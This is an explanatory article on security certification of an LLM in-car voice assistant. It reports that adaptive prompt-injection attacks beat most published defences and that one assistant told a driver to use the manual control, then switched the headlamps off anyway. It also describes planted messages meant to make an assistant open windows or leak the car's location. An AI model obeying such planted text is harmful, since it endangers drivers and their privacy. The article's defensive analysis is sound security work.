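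If 1% of the fleet's commands were ones the assistant should not run immediately, it would receive 50,000 of them a day. GPT-4o's interval would then imply between 75 and 2,200 wrong actions a day. This range shows how wide the uncertainty is. It is not a forecast of incidents, because Afroze and colleagues chose their scenarios to cover the boundaries between responses, not to match what drivers usually say. They warn against reading the error rates as the probability of an incident on the road.

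### When the same request gets different answers

The formula also requires independent trials, so running one scenario three times does not count as three scenarios. Repeating a scenario is still useful, because a language model may do a task correctly in one run and fail it in the next. CAR-bench measures this consistency for an in-car assistant. It has 240 tasks, 58 tools for functions such as navigation, charging and windows, and 19 rules the assistant must follow, such as not having high beams and fog lights on together. Kirmayr and colleagues ran each task three times and reported how many tasks a model solved at least once and how many it solved every time.

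The difference was largest in the 50 tasks that began with an ambiguous request. GPT-5 solved 34 of these (68%) at least once but only 18 (36%) every time. An assessor who ran each task once would have recorded a pass or a fail largely by luck on the 16 tasks that GPT-5 solved only sometimes. The researchers describe GPT-5 checking the weather before opening the sunroof, as the rules required, in some runs and skipping the check in others.

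Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall result. It solved 80% of the ordinary tasks in all three runs, 46% of the ambiguous ones, and 48% of those in which the researchers had removed a tool or some information and expected the assistant to admit that it could not help. In a later challenge on 30 hidden tasks, *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) combined Claude Opus 4.8 with a program that checks its drafts before the driver hears them. The combination solved 80% of the tasks at least once, compared with 67% for the organisers' baseline. It solved 53% every time, compared with 50% for the baseline, a difference of one task.

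A car maker also has to test the model it will ship. In CAR-bench's ordinary tasks, GPT-5 took about 23 seconds per step and solved 66% of the tasks on every attempt, while Gemini 2.5 Flash took about one second per step and solved 48%. Few drivers would wait 23 seconds for a window to open, so a car maker might well present a slow model's results and sell a fast one unless the test report names the exact version and settings.

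### Why the formula does not bound an attacker

The rule of three applies to inputs drawn at random. Suppose 100 of a million possible text messages make the assistant open a window. A tester who sends 3,000 of the million at random will probably see no failure and can correctly report a failure rate below 0.1%. That figure holds for ordinary traffic, but it is almost no help in estimating the risk from a stranger who has found one of the 100 messages, because they can send it whenever they like and it may work nearly every time.

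Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, using attacks adapted to each one. Their programs tried a candidate text on the system and used the result to write the next candidate. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand. Attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for most of them.

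| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions, or repeat the user's request after it | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate program screens the text | Above 90% |
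| PIGuard | A separate program screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice, the second time without the user's request, and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The first two defences had let through as little as 1% of the fixed attack texts in a standard benchmark, and MetaSecAlign 2%. Many of the successful texts did not look hostile. One presented the harmful action as a routine company policy, so it contained nothing for the screening program to flag. Jonas's message could also make its request look routine by saying that the restaurant needs the car's position to keep a parking space.

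On a selected subset of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, and the human attackers, taken together, succeeded every time. An automated test that finds no successful attack is therefore weak evidence of security on its own. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

The researchers gave their attackers generous computing resources because they wanted to know whether the defences worked, not how much computing it would take to break them. Two later studies weaken the objection a car maker might raise, that a stalker lacks such resources. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an inexpensive program using few queries got past all but one of five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent close to zero. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking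 agent that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds, with more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. In both studies, the defences that held were conventional software outside the model.

### How well current models resist

Developers have since trained their models against injection, and fixed attacks now rarely succeed against the best of them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) tests whether stronger attacks still succeed. The researchers built 100 scenarios in which a model works through a user's task with several tools and the attacker controls part of the last tool's reply. The attacker tries to make the model take an unrelated, harmless action. In one scenario, the user is booking a tutor and the planted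 text has to make the model record a set of blood pressure readings. Because the goals are harmless, the model cannot rely on recognising harm, so the tests show whether it obeys planted instructions. Such goals also suit a car, where opening a window or changing the destination does not look like an attack.

Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker and measured the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed. Sixteen copies of the model worked on each scenario in teams of two, shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Together they had 320 attempts.

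| Model under attack | Resisted 150 tries | Resisted all 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so a car maker could run them on its own servers. Their results are bad enough that the approval file should record which model is used.

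The same experiment shows the rule of three failing. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 tries in all 100 scenarios when three weaker Gemini models attacked it, so the rule would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 3%. When Argon itself was the attacker, attacks succeeded in 13 of the same 100 scenarios within the same number of tries.

The figures probably understate how well a finished product would do, because Google's researchers switched off the company's defences outside the model. In a smaller test with those defences on, using scenarios with openly malicious goals, attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. Without them, the model had resisted only 1% of the harder set. The two tests differ in too many ways to credit the external defences with the whole improvement.

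Other measurements vary just as much with the test conditions. Several groups tested Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as successful only if the model did something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, also hid it from the user. Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, the lowest rate, and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded more often in a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built from very strong attacks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. A single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%.

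These four figures for Opus 4.5 can all be correct. The competition's rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded, by skilled and unskilled participants alike, while the benchmark uses attacks that already work well and measures how often at least one of several succeeds. The attempts are also not independent. If they were, a success rate of 4.7% per attempt would produce a break within a hundred attempts 99% of the time, not 63%, so some scenarios must be much harder to break than others. Halden therefore cannot calculate the effect of a hundred messages from the effect of one and has to measure it.

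Dziemian and colleagues also found that successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Participants broke 13 of the 37 scenarios at least once against Opus 4.5. The conditions favoured the attackers, who, unlike a stranger texting a Halden driver, could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

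Attack success rates also depend on which part of the product is attacked. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's August 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time when the attacker wrote to the model directly and 3.77% of the time when the instruction was in a web page, email or tool response. A supplier who gives Halden only the 0.05% figure omits the 3.77% figure, which is the one that applies to Jonas's message.

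### Whether tests can certify an open-ended input

There is a serious argument that no test can certify a component like Halden's assistant. Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the sentences that drivers, strangers and websites can produce. With conventional software, an assessor can often generalise from a few cases because the code treats whole classes of input alike. A language model is not guaranteed to do this, so two sentences with the same meaning may have different effects, and attackers look for the ones that the tests missed. On this view, a certificate based on tests of the model shows only that the testers ran out of attacks to try, while attackers could still find more.

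The argument is right that no finite number of trials can establish the claim "this assistant is secure against prompt injection". But certificates for other products often make weaker claims. A burglar-resistant safe is rated for how many minutes it withstands a certain set of tools, which does not mean that it will never open. An assessor can certify an assistant similarly if the claim specifies the attacker and how many tries it gets. For Halden the claim might read: "In no more than five of 100 scenarios did a specified version of the attack program, with knowledge of our filter and up to 320 tries per scenario, make the assistant operate a window or disclose the car's position."

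Another laboratory can repeat that test and refute the claim. The test can also show Halden which of two filters is better, even if both leave the TARA's risk value at 4. The claim has to specify the model, the standing instructions, the filter, the tools and what the attacker can see, because a change to any of these can change the result. When Kurakin and colleagues let an attacking model read Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning, the share of scenarios that Argon resisted fell from 100% to 92%.

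The difficulty is testing enough tries. If an attacker in a hired car needs a minute for each try, 320 tries take less than six hours. An attack that takes up to a day earns no points for elapsed time on the attack-potential scale, so passing this test would not lower Halden's rating. To support the claim that an attack takes more than a week, Halden would have to test about 3,400 tries per scenario, assuming the attacker works eight hours a day. Several people with several cars would get through those tries sooner.

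An attacker may be able to do most of the work on the model itself and use the car only for final adjustments, because Halden's provider sells the same model to thousands of other customers. Attacks also carry over between models. In the competition, texts that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. A realistic attack budget therefore has to include practice outside the car, which Halden cannot see or limit.

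A security claim also becomes less useful as attackers improve, even if the assistant does not change. Kurakin and colleagues found that models with stronger general hacking skills also tended to be better at writing prompt injections. Anyone can rent such a model, and next year's models will be stronger. A test result from the time of approval still holds for the attacker used in the test, but the authority needs to know how outdated that attacker has become.

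## Limiting what the assistant can do

A limit on what the car will carry out does not become outdated in this way. If the lighting controller in a moving Halden car ignores every request from the assistant to switch off the headlamps, it makes no difference how an attack is worded or which model wrote it. Halden could therefore ask its authority to certify a different claim, that no output of the language model can cause any harm on an agreed list. The assessor would assume that an attacker already controls the model and would examine the enforcement layer, the conventional software that decides whether a requested tool call may run.

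Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, also assume that the model can be subverted. They expect training and attack detectors to improve, but they doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it runs on the current kind of language model. They propose making agents less general so that, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects.

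### Checking the software instead of the model

An assessor can test the enforcement layer without writing any hostile sentences, by disconnecting the model, sending tool calls straight to the layer and comparing its decisions with Halden's documents. If the assistant has 20 commands and the layer distinguishes four vehicle states and three sources of a request, a test program can try all 240 combinations in minutes. The layer can also run in the car, so the authority can examine it in the workshop and it stays the same when the provider changes the model in its cloud. For a layer like this, the authority's usual check that the documented measures are in place comes close to showing that they work.

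Limiting what the assistant can do still leaves gaps. Conventional software has bugs, and testing the 240 combinations would miss one that appears only when two commands arrive within the same second. No table can list every text message the assistant might send. The rules also don't cover harms that nobody listed.

### From a short tool list to a separate network

A manufacturer can begin by keeping the list of tools short and each tool narrow. Halden's headlamp tool could offer only "on" and "automatic", so the model could not select "off". Dewangan and Msahli use a fixed tool list in their design for messages between vehicles and roadside equipment. The model must return its decision in a set format, and software rejects anything that does not fit. The design also limits how often the tools can run and never lets the model operate equipment directly. In simulated tests, the system gave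 no unsafe response in 500 multi-turn attacks and answered within 118 milliseconds. The design also includes a filter and a trained classifier, so the tests do not show how much of the protection comes from the fixed list.

Halden can also apply least privilege, the principle behind mitigation M18, to each task separately. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a version in which the model chooses a set of tools and the surrounding software disables the rest. The model has to choose before it reads any messages, because a message could otherwise influence the choice.

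Other rules depend on the state of the vehicle, since unlocking the doors is reasonable in a car park but dangerous on a motorway. Afroze and colleagues found in their benchmark that even strong models sometimes permit actions they should not, and concluded that carmakers need an independent layer to check tool permissions and vehicle state before any function runs. The layer should read speed and gear from the car's own sensors, because a hostile message could mislead the model into reporting that the car is parked.

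Speaker identification lets the car treat a child in the back seat differently from the driver. Halden can safely use it to withhold permissions, but it is a weak basis for granting dangerous ones, because an attacker can replay or clone the driver's voice, or play sound over it. An impostor may sometimes be able to do anything the driver is allowed to do by voice, so the driver's voice permissions have to be tolerable even when the car has identified the wrong person.

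Finally, a manufacturer can separate the assistant from the driving functions. Halden's assistant has no tool for steering or brakes, but this only helps if the computer it runs on cannot send steering or brake commands by another route. A gateway between the car's internal networks can enforce that by passing on only a few kinds of message from the infotainment system. *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) recommends allowing voice control of infotainment and blocking it for anything critical to safe operation. Headlamps are hard to classify this way because drivers think of them as a convenience setting until the road is dark.

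### Keeping track of where a request came from

Setting the navigation to a new address is correct if the driver asked for it and an attack if the instruction came from a web page. The tool call looks the same either way, so none of these limits can block only the attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that address this by controlling what untrusted text can influence. The table applies them to Halden's assistant.

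| Design | How it would work in the car | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from preset commands and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, though the request itself may contain hostile text |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads any message | Change the content of a planned call, such as the address |
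| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each message and returns only a yes or no | Get its own message wrongly marked |
| Dual model | A planning model handles outside text only through placeholders; a model without tools reads it | Change the value behind a placeholder |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program, and ordinary software runs it | Change the content that passes through the program |
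| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's words once the model has turned them into a tool call | Influence the choice of that tool call |

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, combines the dual-model design with a written program. In the restaurant example, the privileged model receives only the driver's request and writes a program that fetches the message, reads it aloud, has the quarantined model extract the restaurant's name, searches for the address and sets the destination. The quarantined model reads Jonas's words but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the software checks these labels against a written policy.

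If Jonas's message contains the sentence "open all the windows", nothing happens, because the program has no step that opens a window. The message can still supply the wrong restaurant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot change the recipient, but it can change the email's text.

These designs make the assistant somewhat less useful. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025), who work at the security firm SentinelAI, write that CaMeL's default policy rejects any tool call whose inputs depend on untrusted data. They report that CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that face injected instructions. They attribute many of the failures to the policy treating all untrusted data as equally risky, though they don't break the failures down.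 In Halden's case, the default would block the trip to the restaurant, the kind of request people want a conversational assistant for.

Using two models also takes more time because it requires about twice as many model calls. Tallam and Miller estimated that a request involving ten emails could take more than ten seconds with the GPT-4 of the time. They suggest storing safe plans for common requests and replacing the second model with ordinary software where the data has a fixed format. Together, the two changes cut processing time by up to half in their internal tests. These changes would suit a car, where many requests are of a few familiar kinds.

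Tallam and Miller also identify gaps in CaMeL's security. CaMeL treats the user's own words as trusted, so it does not protect against a message that persuades the driver to speak a harmful request. Data can also leak without a forbidden data flow. For example, if a program sends one harmless web request for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can count the requests learns the number.

### A rule table for Halden

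The table below is an invented example of what Halden could put in its approval file. Its decisions are based on the seven in Afroze and colleagues' benchmark. "Outside text" applies to a call if a message, a web page, another agent or a memory entry could have influenced the choice of call or its content. The planning model starts each new request with only the driver's words, so an instruction hidden in yesterday's message cannot take effect when the driver says "thanks".

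| Action | Vehicle state | Source of request | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a window | Below 60 km/h | Driver or passenger | Run |
| Open a window | 60 km/h or faster | Driver or passenger | Leave to the switch on the door |
| Open a window | Any | Outside text | Refuse |
| Switch cabin lights on or off | Any | Driver or passenger | Run |
| Switch headlamps on | Any | Driver | Run |
| Switch headlamps off | Parked | Driver | Run |
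| Switch headlamps off | Moving | Anyone | Refuse and name the manual control |
| Set a destination | Any | Driver | Run |
| Set a destination | Any | Outside text | Show the address and wait for a button press |
| Send a text message | Any | Driver | Show recipient and text, wait for a button press |
| Send a text message | Any | Outside text | Refuse |
| Any other call | Any | Anyone | Refuse |

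Suppose the driver is travelling at 110 km/h at night and says, "Turn off the reading lights." The model should issue a call to turn off the cabin lights, which the layer would run. If the model instead issues a call to turn off the headlamps, the layer reads the speed from the car, blocks the call and directs the driver to the manual control. The headlamps stay on, but the driver has to ask again about the reading lights.

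Suppose Jonas's message carries a planted instruction to open the windows and text the car's position to a stranger. The driver asks for the message and the route. If Halden uses the planning design, the planted instruction never reaches a model that can call a tool. If a mistake at Halden lets the instruction reach such a model, the calls carry the "outside text" label, and the layer refuses both. The destination also depends on Jonas's message, so the address appears on the screen and the driver has to press a button.

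The labels are the most fragile part of this table. Every component that stores or forwards text has to preserve them, and if one drops a label, the system treats a stranger's words as the driver's. The headlamp rule for a moving car would still hold because it doesn't use the label. Halden should write rules that don't depend on labels for the worst harms and use labels to tighten the rest.

### The Lynk & Co crash

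On 25 February 2026, a man was driving a Lynk & Co Z20, an electric SUV, on an unlit stretch of motorway in Guangxi, in southern China. He said, "Lynk, Lynk, turn off all the reading lights," and the car switched off every light, including the headlamps. 吳 reports in *領克語音識別錯熄全車燈光 車主喚開竟答「仲未識喔」 官方回應* that the driver told the assistant to turn them back on but spoke too quickly for it to understand. He tried several more times, and the assistant replied that it could not do that yet. The car hit the guardrail, but nobody was hurt.

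The next day Mu Jun, deputy general manager of Lynk & Co's sales company, confirmed the fault and apologised, as reported in Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026). The company had already sent out a software update, after which drivers could switch off the headlamps of a moving car only by hand. It did not issue a formal recall, according to Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026).

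Owners of other cars then tried similar commands. 世界新聞網's *駕駛喊「關閱讀燈」 領克語音系統竟滅大燈…撞車了* described a test of a Zeekr 007 that was stationary but in drive. The car rejected "turn off the headlights" but obeyed "turn off all the vehicle lights". A Deepal car's assistant told the driver to switch the lights off by hand, but then switched them off anyway. Tesla's and Xiaomi's assistants refused until the car was parked. Zeekr and Deepal corrected their software, and Zeekr's cars now accept these commands only in park and only if they clearly refer to the exterior lights.

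There was no attacker, and the fault may not have involved a language model. Zhang Xiang of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association called it a voice-recognition and logic-control issue in Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026). The missing limit would have mattered just as much in an attack, because anyone whose words the Z20 treated as the driver's could have turned off its lamps with the same command. Zeekr evidently had a safeguard, but it blocked one phrasing and not another, which suggests that it was tied to the wording rather than the lamps. A rule attached to the lamps would have stopped both commands.

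Lynk & Co also let its assistant switch off the headlamps, even though the assistant could not reliably switch them back on. Manual control was limited too. Owners told reporters that the Z20 has no physical headlamp switch and that drivers have to use a menu on the screen. If an assistant can switch something off, the driver needs a way to switch it back on without the assistant.

### What Chinese regulators have changed

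Chinese regulators had begun to restrict screens before the crash. A draft standard of 12 February 2026, begun in 2023, required physical controls for important functions, according to hi-tech.ua's *In China, physical buttons in cars will become a mandatory safety requirement*. Two later drafts deal directly with voice, but neither was in force by early December 2026.

The industry ministry and three other authorities published a notice for comment on 10 October. *China drafts new rules for cars* (2026) reports that while a car is moving, people other than the driver must not be able to operate the headlights, wipers, defroster, doors or bonnet directly by voice. Manufacturers would also have to assess the reliability of voice controls, and cars with touch controls for the lights would need physical ones as well. The rules would apply to new models from 1 January 2027, and makers of models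 already approved would have until 1 July to submit evidence. The ban on voice commands would not have prevented the Lynk & Co crash, because the driver gave the command, but the required physical light control might have let him recover.

A draft lighting standard of 20 October addresses the crash more directly. It would prohibit drivers from switching off any exterior lamp by voice or controlling one by gesture, according to IT之家's *小蓝灯颜色正式进国标、车灯禁止显示文字、禁止用语音关车灯，工信部公开征求意见*. If the driver can switch a lamp on by voice, the car must indicate where the manual switch is. According to 每日经济新闻's *智驾“小蓝灯”迎来国标，拟启用“蓝绿色”标志灯* (2026), the standard would take effect on 1 January 2028, models that already hold an approval would have a transition period of up to four years, and the draft is open for comment until 19 December 2026. The crash is a plausible cause of the draft, but the October notice gives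 a broader reason, that manufacturers were rushing out designs without proper testing.

Both drafts restrict an action and set no standard for how well the assistant understands speech. An inspector can check the lighting rule by asking the assistant to turn off the lights in as many ways as they can think of, or by testing whether the lamp controller accepts that command from the assistant at all. The earlier approval process was poorly suited to catching the fault. It tested cars against existing standards and left recalls to deal with whatever those missed, according to 温州新闻网's *工信部等四部门印发新规征求意见稿* (2026). Zhu Yifang, a policy researcher interviewed for the article, described the October notice as a move towards making manufacturers prove safety at the design stage.

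### Asking the driver to confirm

Two rows of Halden's table rely on the driver, and there are good reasons to doubt that this works. Confirming an action takes the driver's attention away from the road. In 2015, David Strayer and colleagues at the University of Utah tested the voice systems of ten new cars for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. Participants used the systems for tasks such as calling a contact or tuning the radio, and the researchers measured how quickly they reacted to a signal. With the worst systems, reactions took up to 27 seconds to return to normal after the task ended. A car travelling at 110 km/h covers 825 metres in that time.

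The 27-second figure is a maximum for systems that accepted fixed commands and often misheard them, and a single button press should demand less attention than a spoken dialogue. A confirmation therefore won't necessarily distract the driver for that long, but it will still take some attention, possibly while the driver is overtaking a lorry.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users will approve unsafe actions without checking them. Tallam and Miller, who call this problem prompt fatigue, propose sorting actions into tiers. Harmless reading would need only a basic check of where the data came from, changes within the user's own environment would need a light confirmation if any input was untrusted, and irreversible actions such as sending an email would need stronger approval. Halden could follow this by never asking for confirmation before changing the cabin lights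 and by holding unusual messages until the car has stopped.

When an action needs the driver's confirmation, the enforcement layer should build the question from the tool call itself and show the real recipient and text. If the model writes the question, a subverted model can display "Shall I reply to Jonas?" while the tool call sends the car's position to someone else. A button on the steering wheel is also safer than a spoken "yes", which a phone on the passenger seat could play.

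Even with these improvements, the driver may still press the button, so a confirmation is not evidence that no model output can cause the harm. An assessor should treat it as reducing the risk and look for a firm rule wherever the harm would be severe. Under Halden's table, the assistant cannot switch off the headlamps while the vehicle is moving, even if the driver confirms.

### Harm without a dangerous tool

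The enforcement layer examines tool calls, so it cannot stop the false engine warning that Stappen and colleagues describe, which the assistant can speak without calling a tool. Halden can still limit the damage with ordinary software that reserves the car's warning sounds and standard warning phrases for the diagnostic system. The software could also introduce any outside text with a fixed phrase, such as "Message from Jonas", in a different voice. Neither measure stops the model from paraphrasing a stranger's lie in the assistant's usual voice. Tallam and Miller suggest a separate program that scans every answer for suspicious content before the user gets it, but such a program has to judge language, and attacks adapted to screening programs have already defeated several of them.

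A certificate based on the rule table could accurately cover the assistant's control of windows and headlamps, but it would leave out what the assistant might persuade a driver to believe. To assess that kind of harm, Halden has to go back to measuring the model's behaviour.

Rules can partly protect privacy. A web search changes nothing in the car, but it sends text out. If a planted instruction makes the model add the driver's home address to a query or a link, whoever runs the website at the other end can read it. A rule that blocks outgoing text messages would not prevent this. Halden could prevent much of it by having the planning model fix the form of the query in advance, leaving only the restaurant's name to be supplied by a model that has seen Jonas's message but not the home address. The name could still be wrong, but it could not contain an address that the model never received.

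### When the list of tools grows

Manufacturers compete on what their assistants can do, and each new function can be combined with the existing ones. The calendar attack on Gemini needed only two tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and somebody has to consider whether any pair lets a stranger's words affect something important. Tallam and Miller expect access rules in large organisations to become duplicated and inconsistent, and they recommend keeping the rules in one place, in a form that auditors can read.

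Under the last row of Halden's table, the layer refuses any call it does not recognise, so a new tool does nothing until somebody writes a rule for it, and the change is visible in the file. The new rule may still be a bad one, because a product team that wants its feature to work in every situation will be tempted to write "any state, any source, run".

Compound commands are harder to spot. Halden might add a single "good night" tool that closes the windows and turns off every light, for drivers who have just parked at home. The name sounds harmless, so if the layer checked only names, a driver who said "good night" to a child on the phone could turn off the headlamps on the motorway. The rule has to apply where the lamp command is carried out, so that it also covers functions Halden adds later.

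## Certifying the manufacturer's processes

Halden's rule table stays sound only if the people who add new tools also write sensible rules for them, and testing the car before sale cannot show whether they will. Regulation No. 155 deals with this through the certificate for the manufacturer's cyber security management system (CSMS).

### What a CSMS certificate attests

The manufacturer must show that its processes cover the three phases UNECE defines. The development phase ends at type approval. The production phase lasts as long as the company builds the type. The post-production phase continues until no car of that type is still in operation, and a Halden built in 2027 may still be on the road in 2045.

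Paragraph 7.2.2.2 lists the processes the authority must look for. The right-hand column shows what Halden might present for its assistant, and none of that detail comes from the regulation.

| Required process | What Halden could show for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Managing cyber security within the organisation | A named person on call who can switch off any of the assistant's tools |
| Identifying risks | A TARA that covers messages, web pages and sound |
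| Assessing, categorising and treating risks | A written rule for how often a hostile message must succeed to count as a working attack |
| Verifying that risks are managed | A check of the rule table by someone outside the assistant team |
| Testing | Adaptive attacks with a stated number of tries |
| Keeping the risk assessment current | A review for every new tool and every newly published attack |
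| Monitoring, detecting and responding, and checking that measures still work | Analysis of suspicious tool calls, and repeated attack tests |
| Providing data to analyse attacks | Logs that connect each tool call with the text the model had read |

An auditor can confirm that Halden has a testing process without learning how well the assistant did in the tests. A process with 25 tries per scenario fits the requirement's wording as well as one with 25,000, so the level of testing required depends on each authority's methods, as it does for the vehicle.

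The seventh process matters most for a language model. Halden must keep assessing whether its measures are "still effective in the light of new cyber threats and vulnerabilities". A signature check that worked at approval will usually still work three years later, but a filter for hostile text may not, because the models used to write attacks improve. If Halden repeats its 100 attack scenarios every quarter and the number that succeed rises from five to 30, the filter no longer gives the protection described in the approval file, even though the car hasn't changed. UNECE requires continual monitoring, including of cars already registered, but sets no interval for repeating tests.

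### How quickly Halden has to respond

Under paragraph 7.2.2.3, the processes must ensure that the manufacturer mitigates threats and vulnerabilities that require a response "within a reasonable timeframe". The manufacturer uses its own categories to decide which ones require a response, so a TARA that underrates the risk from hostile messages weakens the response as well as the design.

UNECE does not set a number of days for mitigation, and the time needed for an assistant varies widely. Halden can take the window tool off its server's list in minutes and update the filter within a day. Changing the lighting controller requires a software update for the car, and a better-trained model has to come from the provider, perhaps months later. Because a mitigation only has to reduce the risk, Halden can meet the duty by switching a function off while it works on a repair.

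The option to turn functions off is valuable, and most car software does not offer it. *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software* (2025) examined 180 reported vulnerabilities in software for automotive chips and found prolonged delays in patches for some critical modules. A car maker can't switch off a chip that the car needs to drive. But drivers will complain if the assistant stops reading messages for two weeks, and a manager deciding on the evening of an attack will feel that pressure. Halden's process should therefore settle beforehand which functions to turn off first and who may do it.

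### What Halden needs from the model provider

Paragraph 7.2.2.5 requires the manufacturer to show how it will manage its dependence on suppliers and service providers for all of these processes. *Connected and Exposed* (2025), a study from Óbuda University and the University of Oslo, compared the rules for connected cars. According to Help Net Security's *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral*, the study found that suppliers are a weak spot because many standards do not directly hold third parties accountable and manufacturers have to rely on contracts and audits.

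Other laws may require a supplier to report a flaw, but the car maker may not hear of it soon enough, so the contract has to include its own deadline. *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (2026), on software-defined vehicles, points out that notices under the Cyber Resilience Act are not guaranteed to reach the car maker in time.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard also known as EN 304 223, offers a starting point for the other clauses. ETSI is one of Europe's official standards organisations, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard. It contains 13 principles, from secure design to the disposal of old models, and assigns duties by role. The provider is a "developer". Halden is a "system operator", because it builds the model into its own service, and probably also a developer,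 because that role includes anyone who adapts an AI system.

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, and much of what Halden needs is only recommended.

| What Halden needs | Why | Position in EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a fixed, dated version of the model | Test results apply to a known model | Developers should help operators evaluate changes, for example with versioned interfaces |
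| Injection test results, with the method | Input for the TARA | Developers should share test findings |
| Warning of known weaknesses | Halden can limit tools in time | Developers shall tell operators about threats they cannot resolve |
| A record of changes to the provider's own instructions and settings | These can alter the assistant's behaviour without a new model | Developers should keep a log and can make it available |
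| The provider's records of a suspicious request | Reconstructing an attack | Operators shall log actions themselves; no provision on access to a provider's records |
| Permission to attack the model in tests | Providers' terms often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards | None specific to this, though developers shall support operators' testing before deployment |
| Consent to pass confidential material to the authority | The authority must refuse approval if it lacks information | None |

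A contract that only requires the provider to "comply with EN 304 223" would therefore omit several of these items and leave others optional. Halden has to turn each "should" it depends on into a contractual obligation. Whether it can depends partly on size, since a provider with thousands of customers has little reason to write special terms for one car maker. If the provider refuses to give details, Halden can still test the model and give it fewer tools.

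ETSI's introduction names indirect prompt injection as a distinctive risk of AI, but the term does not appear in the requirements. These include a general duty to design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and a duty to grant an AI system only the permissions its function requires. Under a more specific rule, if the provider identifies a threat it cannot resolve, it must tell Halden, and Halden must tell the assistant's users. David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, which suggests that this rule applies to it. Halden would then have to explain to drivers, in accessible language, that a text message could misdirect their assistant. The standard is voluntary, but an authority could reasonably ask a company that cites it for a copy of that notice.

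Governments also worry about dependence on suppliers for reasons beyond any one contract. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a joint risk assessment by EU member states with the Commission and the EU's cyber security agency, covers the vehicles and their supply chains.

### Which logs would reveal an injection

The regulation requires data that supports the analysis of "attempted or successful" attacks. For a successful attack, Halden needs a record of the complete exchange, showing which versions of the model, standing instructions and filter were running, where each piece of text came from, which tool calls the model made, and what the enforcement layer decided. If a driver reports that the car sent its position to a stranger, an investigator can find the call, see that a text message was part of the model's input, and check why the enforcement layer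 allowed the call.

Attempted attacks are harder to detect, and good defences make them harder still. Under the planning design, a planted order to open the windows leaves no unusual tool call in the log, so Halden would have to examine the message itself to notice the attempt. If drivers had two million messages a day read to them and a filter wrongly flagged one in a thousand, there would be 2,000 false alarms a day, each containing someone's private message.

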